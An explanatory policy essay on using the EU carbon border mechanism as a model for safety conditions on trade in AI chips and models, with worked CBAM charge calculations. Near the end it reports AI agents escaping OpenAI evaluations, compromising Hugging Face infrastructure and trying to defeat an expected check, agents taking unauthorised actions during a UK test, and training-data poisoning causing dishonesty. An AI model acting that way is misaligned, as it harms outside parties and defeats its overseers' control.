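# The EU carbon border mechanism as a model for safety conditions on trade in AI chips and models

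## What a border adjustment is and how it differs from a tariff, a ban and an export control

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a European Union charge on the greenhouse gases released in making certain imported goods. It has applied since January 2026 to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, the aim is for foreign producers selling in the EU to face the same carbon costs as EU producers. EU regulators have no authority over a steel mill in India, but the mill's emissions now affect the price of its steel for a buyer in Rotterdam.

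A similar measure might be useful for artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and a government worried about how a foreign company builds them has little direct influence. But it may control access to something the company wants, such as advanced chips or customers, and could make that access depend on verified safety practices, meaning the risk assessment, testing, security, safeguards and oversight a developer uses to limit a model's dangers. No country yet runs such a scheme.

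### How the EU came to charge for carbon at its border

CBAM extends the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), a carbon market that opened in 2005. The EU caps the total emissions of power stations, heavy industry and some transport, and lowers the cap every year. Within the cap it issues allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Companies buy allowances at auction or from one another. Once a year, according to the European Commission, each company must hand over enough allowances to cover its emissions or face heavy fines. A company therefore saves money by cutting emissions when cutting a tonne costs less than buying an allowance. Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer for the news site Carbon Brief, reports that the allowance price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80 a tonne, and that the auctions raised about €43 billion in 2025.

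The market had a poor start, for a reason that bears on any attempt to copy it. In the pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007, the EU had no reliable emissions data and set its caps on estimates. The estimates were too generous, supply far exceeded demand, and in 2007 the price of an allowance fell to zero. Verified figures from the pilot then let the EU set a tighter cap for 2008 onwards. (The financial crisis promptly produced a new surplus, but that was a different problem.)

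Pricing carbon in one place but not next door raises fears of carbon leakage, in which production and its emissions move to wherever climate rules are weaker. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, so the EU would lose a factory without reducing global emissions. If the foreign factory were dirtier, emissions would rise. Moore (2026), in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*, adds that the prospect of leakage may deter leaders from pricing carbon in the first place. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2024) found essentially no evidence of leakage, but noted that the industries most likely to move had so far escaped most of the carbon price.

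They escaped it through free allocation, the EU's first answer to leakage. The EU gave companies exposed to foreign competition many of their allowances for free. Nearly all allowances were free in the pilot phase. Auctions became the normal method in 2013, but about 43% of allowances are still free, according to Dwyer, and heavy industry gets the most. Under the benchmarks the Commission proposed for 2026 to 2030, free allowances would cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*.

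Free allocation keeps a steelmaker competitive by sparing it most of the cost that was supposed to make it cut emissions. This weakens the incentive to cut, though the company can still gain by selling any allowances it does not use. Carbon Brief observes that emissions from EU heavy industry have not fallen considerably since 1990, despite two decades under the carbon market.

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) leaves domestic producers paying for their emissions and charges for the emissions of foreign producers as well. The Commission floated the idea informally in 2007 and formally proposed it in 2021, and it became law in May 2023. From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. Goods imported in 2026 are the first to carry a charge, although importers cannot buy the certificates for them until 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM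 certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The charge started at 2.5% of the emissions involved and is due to reach 100% in 2034, when free allocation of emission allowances to the same industries is due to end. The charge has to rise as free allocation falls, because an EU steelmaker that received free allowances while importers paid the full charge would be protected twice.

The EU is finding it hard to replace free allowances with the border charge. In July 2026 the Commission proposed letting free allocation run until 2038, on condition that the companies receiving it submit plans to invest in cutting emissions. In November the member governments and the European Parliament agreed in principle on roughly 121 million extra free allowances between 2026 and 2030 for industries at risk of leakage, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors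 millions in free allowances* (2026). The 2038 date is only a proposal and the November deal still needs formal approval, but both suggest that an industry does not readily give up an exemption in return for a charge on its foreign rivals.

Leakage can also move down the supply chain. A charge on imported steel raises costs for EU companies that make things out of steel, and their customers may import the finished goods instead. *Carbon Border Adjustments*, a report from the US research institute Resources for the Future, pointed out this weakness before CBAM took effect. On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to extend CBAM to 417 more products rich in steel and aluminium from the start of 2028. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), this would raise the value of imports under the charge from €111 billion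 to €265 billion a year. Parliament and Council still have to formally adopt the deal.

### The three parts of a border adjustment

A border adjustment is a charge on imports that matches a cost domestic producers bear under domestic rules. A credit reduces the charge by whatever the producer has already paid abroad.

Suppose an EU allowance costs €80 and a Turkish steelmaker has already paid €30 per tonne of emissions in Turkey's own carbon market. Once free allocation has ended, the importer owes the remaining €50, which brings the total carbon cost to €80 per tonne emitted, the same as for German steel. The importer pays by buying CBAM certificates, one per tonne of emissions, and the Commission bases their price on the ETS auctions so that imported and EU goods face the same carbon cost. According to Mondaq, while free allocation lasts, the importer owes fewer certificates to account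 for the free allowances that EU producers receive.

The credit is easy to abuse, because a foreign government could charge its steelmakers a carbon price and quietly refund it. The EU's rules therefore count only what the producer paid, minus free allowances, refunds and other compensation (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Importers can deduct the cost of carbon taxes, fees and mandatory trading schemes, including the carbon markets in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They get no deduction if a country cuts emissions through ordinary regulation, though the charge is lower if the exporters' factories are cleaner.

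Governments that regulate AI developers impose duties (to test, to report, to secure their systems) and do not sell permits for unsafe conduct, so a border adjustment for AI would have no allowance price to copy. Two bills in the US Senate would base a border adjustment on something else. The Clean Competition Act would charge only for emissions above the US average for the same product. In an example from Resources for the Future, an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of a product that took 2 tonnes of emissions per tonne to make, against a US average of 0.5, and pays on the excess of 1,500 tonnes. The FAIR Act is closer to the AI case. It would set the fee for each sector at the average cost of complying with US climate regulations, and would charge nothing on goods from countries with stricter policies. In principle, a government could work out the cost of a safety duty in the same way, though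 it is far from obvious how well it could do so.

A third US bill, the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, would charge imports but not domestic producers. Moore notes that the US proposals would take the place of an economy-wide carbon price and have partly geopolitical aims. Without a domestic charge, there is nothing to adjust for, and the import charge is a tariff that varies with carbon. An AI rule that required safety evidence from foreign developers but not from domestic ones would have the same defect.

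### Tariffs, bans, standards and export controls

Four other instruments do neighbouring jobs, and public argument often runs them together with border adjustments.

| Instrument | Example | What the outcome depends on | What gets the goods across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border adjustment | CBAM on imported steel | The factory's emissions and any carbon price already paid | Payment, which shrinks as emissions fall |
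| Ordinary tariff | The EU's standard 10% duty on imported cars | The type of good and its country of origin | Payment |
| Import ban | The EU's ban on Russian coal | The type of good and its country of origin | Nothing |
| Product standard | The EU Batteries Regulation | Whether the good and its maker meet the rule | Proof of compliance |
| Export control | The US licence rule for advanced AI chips bound for China | The chip's performance, its destination and its user | A licence, which officials may refuse |

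Critics dispute the distinction between a border adjustment and a tariff. Chinese officials call CBAM a carbon tariff, and Resources for the Future concedes that to an exporter it looks no different from a tariff in proportion to carbon content. For the company that pays, the critics have a point, but the two differ in how the charge can be reduced. The CBAM charge falls if the factory emits less. It also falls if the factory's own government starts charging for carbon, in which case that government keeps the revenue. An ordinary duty on a car stays the same whether the plant runs on coal or wind, and whether or not its government charges for carbon.

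CBAM also differs from a ban, a standard or a licence because payment is enough. An importer needs official authorisation and has to buy and surrender certificates, but no level of emissions disqualifies the steel itself. The Batteries Regulation is stricter in this respect. Policy Center for the New South's *Carbon Conditionality and Market Access* (2026) describes it as tying market participation to disclosure of a battery's lifetime carbon footprint and to a traceable supply chain. A maker that cannot produce the figures cannot pay a fee instead. This is conditional market access in the full sense, meaning that goods, services or buyers get in only if they meet a stated standard.

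Officials have even more discretion under an export control, because they weigh who the buyer is and what the buyer may do with the goods.

A border charge and a ban differ partly in degree. Resources for the Future describes fees that rise until exporters of the most polluting goods lose the US market, and a fee of that size works much like a ban. But the choice between a charge and a ban matters more for AI than for carbon. One extra tonne of carbon dioxide does very little harm, so the EU can let one company emit it as long as total emissions fall. The harm people fear from AI could come from a single badly secured model, and paying a charge beforehand would not prevent it.

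### Chips, models and the borders they cross

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, often counted in arithmetic operations. Most of it comes from specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. In a training run, a developer links many thousands of these chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months to produce a model or a new version of one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

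A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Others, including several Chinese developers, publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, and they cannot take them back afterwards.

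Trade in AI crosses borders in several forms. Chips are goods and pass through customs. A developer can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use the compute without moving any hardware. API access is a service, and published weights can be downloaded. CBAM depends on goods passing through customs, where every consignment of steel has an importer, a customs code and a point of entry. Resources for the Future treats product-level accounting as the one design choice with no alternative, because a border adjustment applies to traded products rather than firms and has to fit the product codes that customs services use. Safety practices, however, are mostly a property of the firm, and API calls have no customs code.

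CBAM applies to imports, whereas chip controls apply to exports. The EU has leverage over foreign steelmakers because they want to sell to its customers, but they can sell elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Ian Mitchell of the Center for Global Development told Carbon Brief that most of the trade CBAM affects would go to places without such a charge. The United States has leverage over foreign AI developers because they want chips that few other suppliers can match. Its rules use a measure of chip speed, total processing performance (TPP), to decide which chips need a licence. A developer that cannot get a licensed chip has to find another supplier, rent access to chips, smuggle them or go without. Which kind of leverage is stronger depends on how good the steelmakers' and developers' alternatives are.

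The timing also differs. A steel mill has already released its emissions by the time its steel reaches the EU, so a verifier can check a finished record. A chip is exported before it is used for training, so any safety condition on its sale has to rely on the buyer's past conduct, a promise, or some way of checking after delivery. A condition on selling models into a market would be closer to CBAM, because the training run would already be over.

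### The argument in six premises

An AI scheme would aim to prevent a version of leakage. If one country requires its own developers to follow expensive safety practices, riskier work may move abroad, or foreign rivals may gain an advantage by not following them. The proposed remedy is for a country, or a group of them, to make access to advanced chips or to its market for AI models conditional on verified safety practices, and so improve safety practices abroad. This would work only if six conditions hold.

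1. **A unit can be measured.** Some quantity or defined standard can do for safety practices what the tonne does for carbon, so that officials can compare one developer with another.
2. **A shortfall can be priced or barred.** A government can either put a defensible charge on falling short of the standard or draw a line below which it refuses access.
3. **Claims can be verified.** Independent inspectors can check what a foreign developer says about its own practices, including when the developer or its government would rather they did not.
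4. **Access can be withheld.** The country imposing the condition controls something that developers need and cannot easily rent, copy, smuggle or buy elsewhere.
5. **Others will respond.** Foreign developers and governments will mostly raise their standards, and will not mostly divert their trade, retaliate or build their own supply.
6. **Trade law permits it.** The scheme can satisfy the rules against discrimination between countries and between foreign and domestic producers, or qualify for an exception to them.

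## How the EU calculates the carbon charge on an import

The EU already has a unit and a price for carbon, and a way of checking what producers declare. Suppose a German distributor buys 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil from an Indian mill. Hot-rolled coil is steel that a mill rolls flat while red-hot and then winds up for transport. The coil clears customs in Hamburg in February 2026.

The distributor declares the coil to customs under product code 7208 37, which covers steel between 4.75 and 10 millimetres thick, and this code determines whether CBAM applies. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), the consolidated text of the CBAM law, lists the codes covered, which include most iron and steel and some finished articles, such as tubes, tanks and screws, but not scrap or several alloys. The charge counts only carbon dioxide for steel, but it also counts nitrous oxide for most fertilisers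 and perfluorocarbons, very potent greenhouse gases that smelters release, for aluminium. Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland are exempt because those countries belong to the EU carbon market or have linked their own to it. The list of covered goods will grow in 2028 if the provisional deal of December 2026 becomes law.

### Who has to pay

The importer owes the charge, not the mill. Only an "authorised CBAM declarant" may bring in listed goods above a small yearly amount, and customs officers must refuse anyone else. To get this status, the distributor applies to the responsible authority in Germany, which checks that it can afford its obligations and has no record of serious offences against customs or tax rules. A company less than two financial years old must also provide a bank guarantee. (Importers that applied by 31 March 2026 could carry on importing while they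 waited for an answer.)

An importer is exempt if it brings in no more than 50 tonnes of steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser combined in a year. The exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. An importer that goes over 50 tonnes owes the charge on everything it brought in that year, including the first 50. Splitting purchases among several companies does not avoid the charge, because the authorities must disregard arrangements that have no genuine commercial purpose. Each year the Commission checks that the exemption covers no more than 1% of the emissions in imported goods, and it adjusts the threshold if the trade has changed.

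An exemption by size would be much riskier for AI, where a small company could release a dangerous model.

The mill has no duty to do anything, but the distributor needs its emissions data. According to the text of the law on EUR-Lex, a foreign producer can register its plant with the Commission for five years, have the plant's emissions verified, and disclose the result to the importers it chooses. It can leave the register at any time.

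### The emissions in a tonne of steel

Embedded emissions are the greenhouse gases that come from making a good, including those from making its covered input materials. The operator of the plant adds up what the plant emitted over the reporting period, assigns a share to each product, adds the emissions embedded in the inputs, and divides by output:

*embedded emissions per tonne = (emissions from the production process + emissions embedded in the inputs) ÷ tonnes produced*

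Suppose the Indian mill makes its coil from slabs, which are thick blocks of cast steel. Heating and rolling the slabs releases 0.11 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coil. The mill needs 1.05 tonnes of slab for each tonne of coil because some metal is wasted, and making each tonne of slab in the blast furnace and steelworks produces 1.8 tonnes of emissions. The slabs contribute 1.05 × 1.8 = 1.89 tonnes, so the coil's embedded emissions are 0.11 + 1.89 = 2.0 tonnes per tonne.

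If the mill had counted only the emissions from its own rolling, the coil would have looked almost carbon-free. Any company could then lower its declared emissions by buying slabs from someone else, so the rules also count emissions from the plant that made the input. This applies only to inputs that are on the CBAM list and come from countries without an exemption. The total excludes emissions from mining the ore and shipping the coil to Hamburg.

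The charge covers emissions from generating the electricity a plant uses, which the regulation calls "indirect", for cement, fertilisers and processed iron ore. For other steel products, aluminium and hydrogen, it covers only direct emissions. The charge on steel made by melting scrap with coal-fired electricity therefore leaves out the power station's emissions. The main argument for excluding indirect emissions is that EU governments may compensate their own producers of these goods for the carbon cost in their electricity bills. But the exclusion understates the emissions of electric steelmaking in countries that burn a lot of coal.

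The Commission could build on existing methods because EU factories had been measuring their emissions for the carbon market since 2005. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2547 adapts those methods for imports. An importer that wants to declare a plant's actual emissions needs an accredited verifier to confirm them, normally after a visit to the plant.

### What happens without a verified figure

Instead of getting a verified emissions figure, an importer can use a default value that the EU assigns to the good. For most goods, the Commission starts from the average emissions of that product in the country that exported it. If it has no reliable data for the country, it takes the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product. The default for an input of unknown origin is that of the country with the highest emissions, so an importer cannot avoid a high default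 by claiming not to know where an input came from.

The Commission then adds a mark-up to the average. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2621 sets the mark-up at 10% for goods imported in 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028, except for fertilisers, where it stays at 1%. The average for Indian hot-rolled coil is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, so an importer without a verified figure must declare 4.708 tonnes in 2026. If the average stays the same, this rises to 5.136 tonnes in 2027 and 5.564 in 2028.

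Without a mark-up, the default would favour the dirtiest mills. If every importer could choose between a mill's actual emissions and the national average, mills cleaner than average would pay for verification and dirtier mills would rely on the average, which would then understate the emissions of nearly everyone who used it. The mark-up narrows this gap but does not close it. Coil from an Indian mill that emits 5 tonnes per tonne of coil still incurs a lower charge under the 2026 default than under the mill's actual figure, and will until the mark-up rises in 2027.

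The size of the mark-up is partly a guess. According to the regulation's preamble, which appears in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme*, the Commission found it hard to verify that data from individual foreign plants were good enough, so it looked at how far EU plants differ from the EU average and assumed that foreign plants vary in a similar way. It phased in the mark-up to avoid a sudden jump in prices and because there might be too few verifiers in 2026 for every importer that wanted one.

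The figures are still changing. The European Commission's *CBAM legislation and guidance* lists a July 2026 regulation that corrected the default values, and the Commission has to revise those values and the mark-ups by December 2027.

The default value may be the most useful part of CBAM for an AI scheme. It gets information out of companies that the EU has no power to inspect, by making it more expensive to withhold emissions data than to disclose it for all but the highest emitters. To set the default, the Commission first needed a credible average, and it had the reports that importers filed before the charge began to help it estimate one.

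### From emissions to certificates

The distributor does not owe a certificate for every tonne of embedded emissions yet, because EU steelmakers still get many of their allowances for free. The calculation subtracts a matching amount:

*certificates owed = mass × (embedded emissions per tonne − free allocation adjustment per tonne) − credit for a carbon price paid abroad*

The charge, in certificates, is **C = M × (E − A) − K**, where M is the mass of the goods in tonnes, E is the embedded emissions per tonne, A is the adjustment per tonne, and K is the credit in certificates.

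The adjustment has three ingredients, which the preamble to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620, on Europalov, sets out:

**A = F × S × B**

B is the benchmark, an emissions level per tonne of product that the Commission derives from the benchmarks it uses to allocate free allowances inside the EU. For hot-rolled coil from a blast furnace, it is 1.370 tonnes. F, the "CBAM factor", is the share of free allocation that remains, which is 97.5% in 2026. S is a correction factor that the Commission uses to reduce all free allowances when companies qualify for more than the total available. It equals 1 when no reduction is needed, as the examples below assume. The 2026 adjustment for the coil is 0.975 × 1 × 1.370, or about 1.336 tonnes.

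This makes the starting rate of 2.5% misleading. GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026* points out that 2.5% is the part of the *benchmark* that importers can no longer deduct, and that they also pay for all emissions above the benchmark. Importers start by paying for 2.5% of a product's emissions only if those emissions exactly match the benchmark. If the distributor owed 2.5% of the coil's emissions, it would need 50 certificates for the 1,000 tonnes. It needs 664 because the coil's emissions of 2.0 tonnes per tonne are well above the benchmark.

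The benchmark also depends on how the steel was made, and steel from melted scrap gets a much smaller deduction than steel from a blast furnace. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex (2025), an importer that declares actual emissions must calculate the deduction from the plant's actual process and inputs, while an importer that uses default emissions must use a default deduction. This prevents importers from combining a scrap-based mill's low emissions with a blast furnace's larger deduction.

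### What a certificate costs

The European Commission sets the certificate price by averaging the closing prices of the EU's allowance auctions, giving more weight to larger auctions, according to its *Price of CBAM certificates*. For goods imported in 2026, the price depends on the quarter in which they arrived. The price for January to March was €75.36, so the distributor will pay that for each certificate in 2027. The second-quarter price was €75.28, according to the Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates*. Oral (2026), in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, reported an increase for the third quarter.

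Importers in 2026 therefore learn the price only after the quarter has ended. The Commission published the first-quarter figure on 7 April, and by then the distributor may well have sold the coil at a fixed price.

From 2027, the certificate price will change weekly, based on the previous week's auctions. The charge will depend on when the importer buys the certificate rather than when the goods arrived, so an importer that expects allowance prices to rise can buy early.

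A certificate costs the same as an allowance, but there is no cap on certificates, so importers cannot drive up the price by competing for them. An importer with too many can only sell them back to the authorities for what it paid.

### Credit for a carbon price paid abroad

If the Indian mill has already paid for its emissions in India, the distributor can claim a credit. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498 contains the detailed rules. The credit excludes anything the producer got back, and Haas reports that the foreign carbon price must apply to goods for the home market as well as to exports. Otherwise a government could tax only the steel bound for Europe and collect money that would have gone to the EU.

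The mill has to document its payments on a Commission template, with records of permit purchases and any rebates, and an independent certifier has to confirm them. The importer then converts the payment into certificates:

**K = carbon price paid, in euros ÷ average certificate price for the year**

Because the conversion uses the yearly average certificate price, a euro of carbon price paid abroad can save the importer more or less than a euro at the border. If certificates cost €75 in the quarter when the goods arrived but averaged €80 over the year, each euro of carbon price paid abroad saves the importer about 94 cents.

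An importer can instead use a default carbon price, which the Commission may publish for each country from 2027. An importer that used default values for emissions must also use the default carbon price. Going without verification can therefore raise the charge in two ways, because the importer declares higher emissions and cannot claim a deduction for the carbon price the mill actually paid.

Turkey is an important test of these rules because it is the second-largest exporter of CBAM goods to the EU by weight, according to Oral. It published the regulation for its own carbon market in August 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye unveils Emissions Trading System regulation*). In November the EU named that market in the annex to the credit rules (Taşkın, 2026, *Türkiye'nin emisyon ticaret sistemi AB'nin karbon tüzüğünde yer aldı*).

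A place in the annex lets importers of Turkish steel claim credit for any carbon price the mill has paid, but it does not exempt the steel from the charge. If Turkey hands out most of its permits for free in the early years, as the EU did, its mills will have paid very little and importers will get very little credit. For a full exemption, Turkey would have to link its carbon market to the EU's, as Switzerland has, and give its producers no rebates that EU producers do not get.

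Much of the world has no carbon price to credit against the charge. A Commission document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments share papers, counts about 80 carbon taxes and carbon markets in 95 jurisdictions, but they covered only about 28% of global emissions in 2025.

### The bill for 1,000 tonnes of coil

The table applies the formula to the coil from India. The default value, mark-up, benchmark and certificate price are the EU's figures for the first quarter of 2026. The verified figure of 2.0 tonnes comes from the slab example. The carbon price in India is an assumed net €5 for each of the 2,000 tonnes emitted, or €10,000 in total. The last two rows keep the certificate price at €75.36 to isolate the effect of ending free allocation, though the real price in 2034 could be very different.

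| Case | Emissions per tonne (E) | Adjustment per tonne (A) | Certificates owed (C) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default value, 2026 | 4.708 | 1.336 | 3,372 | €254,133 |
| Verified figure, 2026 | 2.000 | 1.336 | 664 | €50,058 |
| Verified figure, 2026, with €10,000 paid in India | 2.000 | 1.336 | 532 | €40,058 |
| Verified figure, free allocation gone | 2.000 | 0 | 2,000 | €150,720 |
| Default value with 30% mark-up, free allocation gone | 5.564 | 0 | 5,564 | €419,303 |

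The first row agrees with an outside calculation. Smith, in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, gives a cost of €254.13 per tonne for this product from India on default values, which is the same to the cent. A manager at the carbon-accounting company CarbonChain told Smith that actual values could cut the cost to about a fifth, and a mill at 2.0 tonnes gets almost exactly that reduction. (The rows with a verified figure use the same benchmark of 1.370 for simplicity. A real declaration would build the adjustment from the mill's own inputs and might come out slightly different.)

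Verification saves the distributor about €204,000 on this consignment. About €32,000 of that comes from avoiding the mark-up, and the other €172,000 comes from the difference between this mill's emissions and the Indian average. The saving therefore depends mostly on how clean the mill is compared with other Indian mills. A mill at exactly the Indian average would save its customer €32,000, which may still make verification worthwhile, especially as one verification can serve all the mill's European customers. A mill that emits more than 4.708 tonnes would lose money by being verified.

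The payment in India makes less difference. It takes €10,000 off a bill of €50,000, but the mill had to pay that amount first, so the total carbon cost of the steel stays the same. As long as India's carbon price stays this far below the EU's, most of the revenue will go to Europe.

### How the charge rises to 2034

Under current law, the EU reduces free allocation slowly at first and then quickly. If the benchmark and the certificate price stayed at their early 2026 levels, the bill for a verified 1,000 tonnes of the same coil would change as follows.

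| Year of import | Share of benchmark deducted | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €50,058 |
| 2027 | 95% | €52,639 |
| 2028 | 90% | €57,801 |
| 2029 | 77.5% | €70,707 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €97,550 |
| 2031 | 39% | €110,455 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €123,361 |
| 2033 | 14% | €136,266 |
| 2034 onwards | 0% | €150,720 |

The cost rises by less than a sixth between 2026 and 2028, then by more than two-thirds over the next two years. The hardest part of the phase-out is still to come, and lawmakers may soften it. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder 2026), a commentary for the climate think tank Sandbag, criticises both the Commission's July 2026 plan and a September draft by Peter Liese, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, which would also increase free allocation. Sandbag campaigns for a stricter carbon market, but nobody disputes the direction of the proposals.

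Any such change would also affect the charge on the Indian coil. The regulation ties the importer's deduction to the free allowances that EU producers receive, so if the EU charges its own steelmakers less, it must also charge less on imported steel. A government that wanted to protect its industry might prefer to lower the charge only for domestic producers, but the EU would have to change the law to do that.

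### Declaring, paying and being caught

By 30 September 2027, the distributor must declare how much it imported in 2026, the embedded emissions and the number of certificates it owes, and surrender those certificates. If it used actual emissions, it must also attach the verifier's report. It does all this in the CBAM registry, the Commission's online system. The Commission can check the declaration against customs records for four more years, and can audit the distributor at the distributor's offices.

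From 2027, the distributor must hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions in its imports so far that year, after the adjustment for free allocation. It can base this amount on default values without the mark-up, or on the certificates it surrendered for the same goods the year before. If it has too many certificates, it can request a refund by 31 October, within limits. Silva reports that certificates covering 2026 imports can be refunded only in 2027, and that the Commission will cancel any left over on 1 November of that year.

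An importer that surrenders too few certificates pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, the same as an EU factory that falls short in the carbon market. It must still hand over the missing certificates, so it can't save money by paying the fine instead. The authority may reduce the penalty if the mistake came from false information supplied by the mill or the verifier. This is sensible, because an importer in Hamburg has little means of knowing what happens inside an Indian steelworks, but it also gives the importer less reason to find out.

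According to the text on EUR-Lex, the authority calculates the penalty from default values, including the mark-up. If the distributor surrendered no certificates for its 1,000 tonnes, the fine would cover 3,372 certificates and come to at least €337,000, even if the mill's verified emissions would have required only 664. A company that imported the same coil without authorisation would face a fine three to five times as large, or at least €1 million, for steel that should have cost it about €50,000 in certificates.

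## What could be measured in place of carbon

The bill for the Indian coil depends on one number, the 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide embedded in each tonne of steel. A scheme for AI safety would need a different measure. Officials in different countries would have to get roughly the same result when they applied it to the same developer, and a better result would have to mean less danger.

### What makes a tonne of carbon dioxide a workable unit

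Everyone can count carbon dioxide the same way. A tonne from a mill in Odisha warms the planet as much as a tonne from the Ruhr. Other greenhouse gases convert to carbon dioxide at agreed rates, so one figure can cover several pollutants. A tonne of nitrous oxide from a fertiliser plant, for example, counts as more than 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Emissions also add up along a supply chain, as they did from slab to coil. According to the National Law Review, a producer may combine actual values for some inputs with default values for others, and the two can be added because both are in tonnes.

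The producer can then assign the total to particular goods by dividing it by the quantity of goods in what the European Commission's *Takeaways of webinar 2* calls a functional unit, a category of goods with similar function, performance or quality. By default, this quantity is the tonnes of goods under one customs code, so each consignment's share of the emissions is proportional to its weight.

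Embedded emissions track climate harm closely because they cause it. They are also fixed once a mill has made the steel, so nothing a distributor later does with it can change them.

The carbon emitted to make a factory's electricity is hard to measure, because power stations feed a shared grid and nobody can say which of them supplied that factory. Where these indirect emissions count, the law normally assigns a default value, and a producer that wants to use an actual figure needs evidence that a verifier can check. Either a direct line from the power station or a contract to buy its electricity qualifies. The contract is much weaker evidence, because a cement works could sign one with an old hydroelectric dam and lower its declared emissions while power stations on the grid burned as much coal as before.

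The boundary between direct and indirect emissions is also partly a convention. *What are direct and indirect emissions?*, a guide from the WTO Center, a Vietnamese trade information service, explains that heating counts as direct even if it comes from outside the plant, while electricity counts as indirect. So if a neighbouring coal plant sells an aluminium smelter both steam and power, the smelter must count the coal burned for the steam but not the coal burned for the power, even though the power usually requires burning far more coal.

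These disputes are about where to draw a line, not about what a tonne of carbon dioxide is, so the EU can settle them by writing a rule.

### Harm during production and harm from the product

All the damage CBAM charges for in a steel coil happened at the mill or its suppliers. The coil itself is harmless, and it works as well for a German buyer as the cleanest steel on the market. An AI model, by contrast, can do harm both while a company is developing it and after a customer has it.

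An incident in July 2026 shows how harm can happen during development. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) recounts how AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, broke out of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and had not bought the agents. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but they kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had got them and looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader performed no such check.

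Testing an AI system can also cause harm, whereas a verifier who visits a steelworks runs no comparable risk of adding to its emissions. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

Harm from the product comes later, such as when a customer uses a model to attack a network or an agent deletes files it should have left alone. Unlike the harm done in training, this harm grows with the number of users.

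Harm from how a model is developed and harm from how it is used call for different rules. CBAM applies to how a good was made, and a similar rule for AI would cover whether the developer kept its experiments contained and its weights secure. A product standard applies to what the good does once the buyer has it, so a developer could meet one kind of rule and fail the other.

A condition on sales also misses any model that its developer never sells. CBAM has this gap too, since it doesn't charge for Indian steel sold in India, but it still covers half the emissions of a mill that exports half of a uniform output to the EU. An AI company might keep its most dangerous model for internal use and export only the safer ones. A condition on chips could still reach that company, because it needs chips to train both the dangerous model and the safer ones.

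### How four candidates compare with carbon

A government could try to measure the computation used in training, the results of safety tests, the developer's practices, or the quality of oversight in the developer's country.

| | Training compute | Safety test results | Developer's practices | Country's oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would count | The developer, with a check by the owner of the chips | Independent or government testers | Auditors | Other governments |
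| Counted the same way everywhere? | Almost, but there is no standard method | Only if testers use the same set-up | No | No |
| Adds up along a supply chain? | Partly | No | No | No |
| Can be assigned to a consignment? | To a model | To a model with particular tools and instructions | To a company | To a country |
| Tracks the harm? | Loosely | Closely, for the behaviour tested | Indirectly | Weakly |
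| Fixed once the product is made? | Yes, for the original training run | No | No | No |

### The case for training compute, and the replies

Compute is the nearest thing AI has to the tonne. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, points out that cloud companies already meter, log and bill it, and compares this to measuring carbon at the smokestack. (Christoph would use it for tradable permits, with riskier developers needing more of them.)

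A developer counts compute by multiplying the speed of its chips by their number and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips about a year.

Heim and Koessler make the best case for measuring training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. A developer cannot easily cheat, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. The developer can estimate the amount before training starts, early enough for a regulator to require precautions, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design or training data.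 Because compute costs money, a threshold spares small companies. By their estimate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

But compute does not measure safety. Two developers who each carried out a training run of 10²⁶ operations would get the same score, even if only one of them screened its data, guarded the weights and tested the model before release. Even a small difference in data can matter, and it would not show up in a count of operations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that bad examples making up 1% to 5% of the training data were enough to cause dishonesty in other areas.

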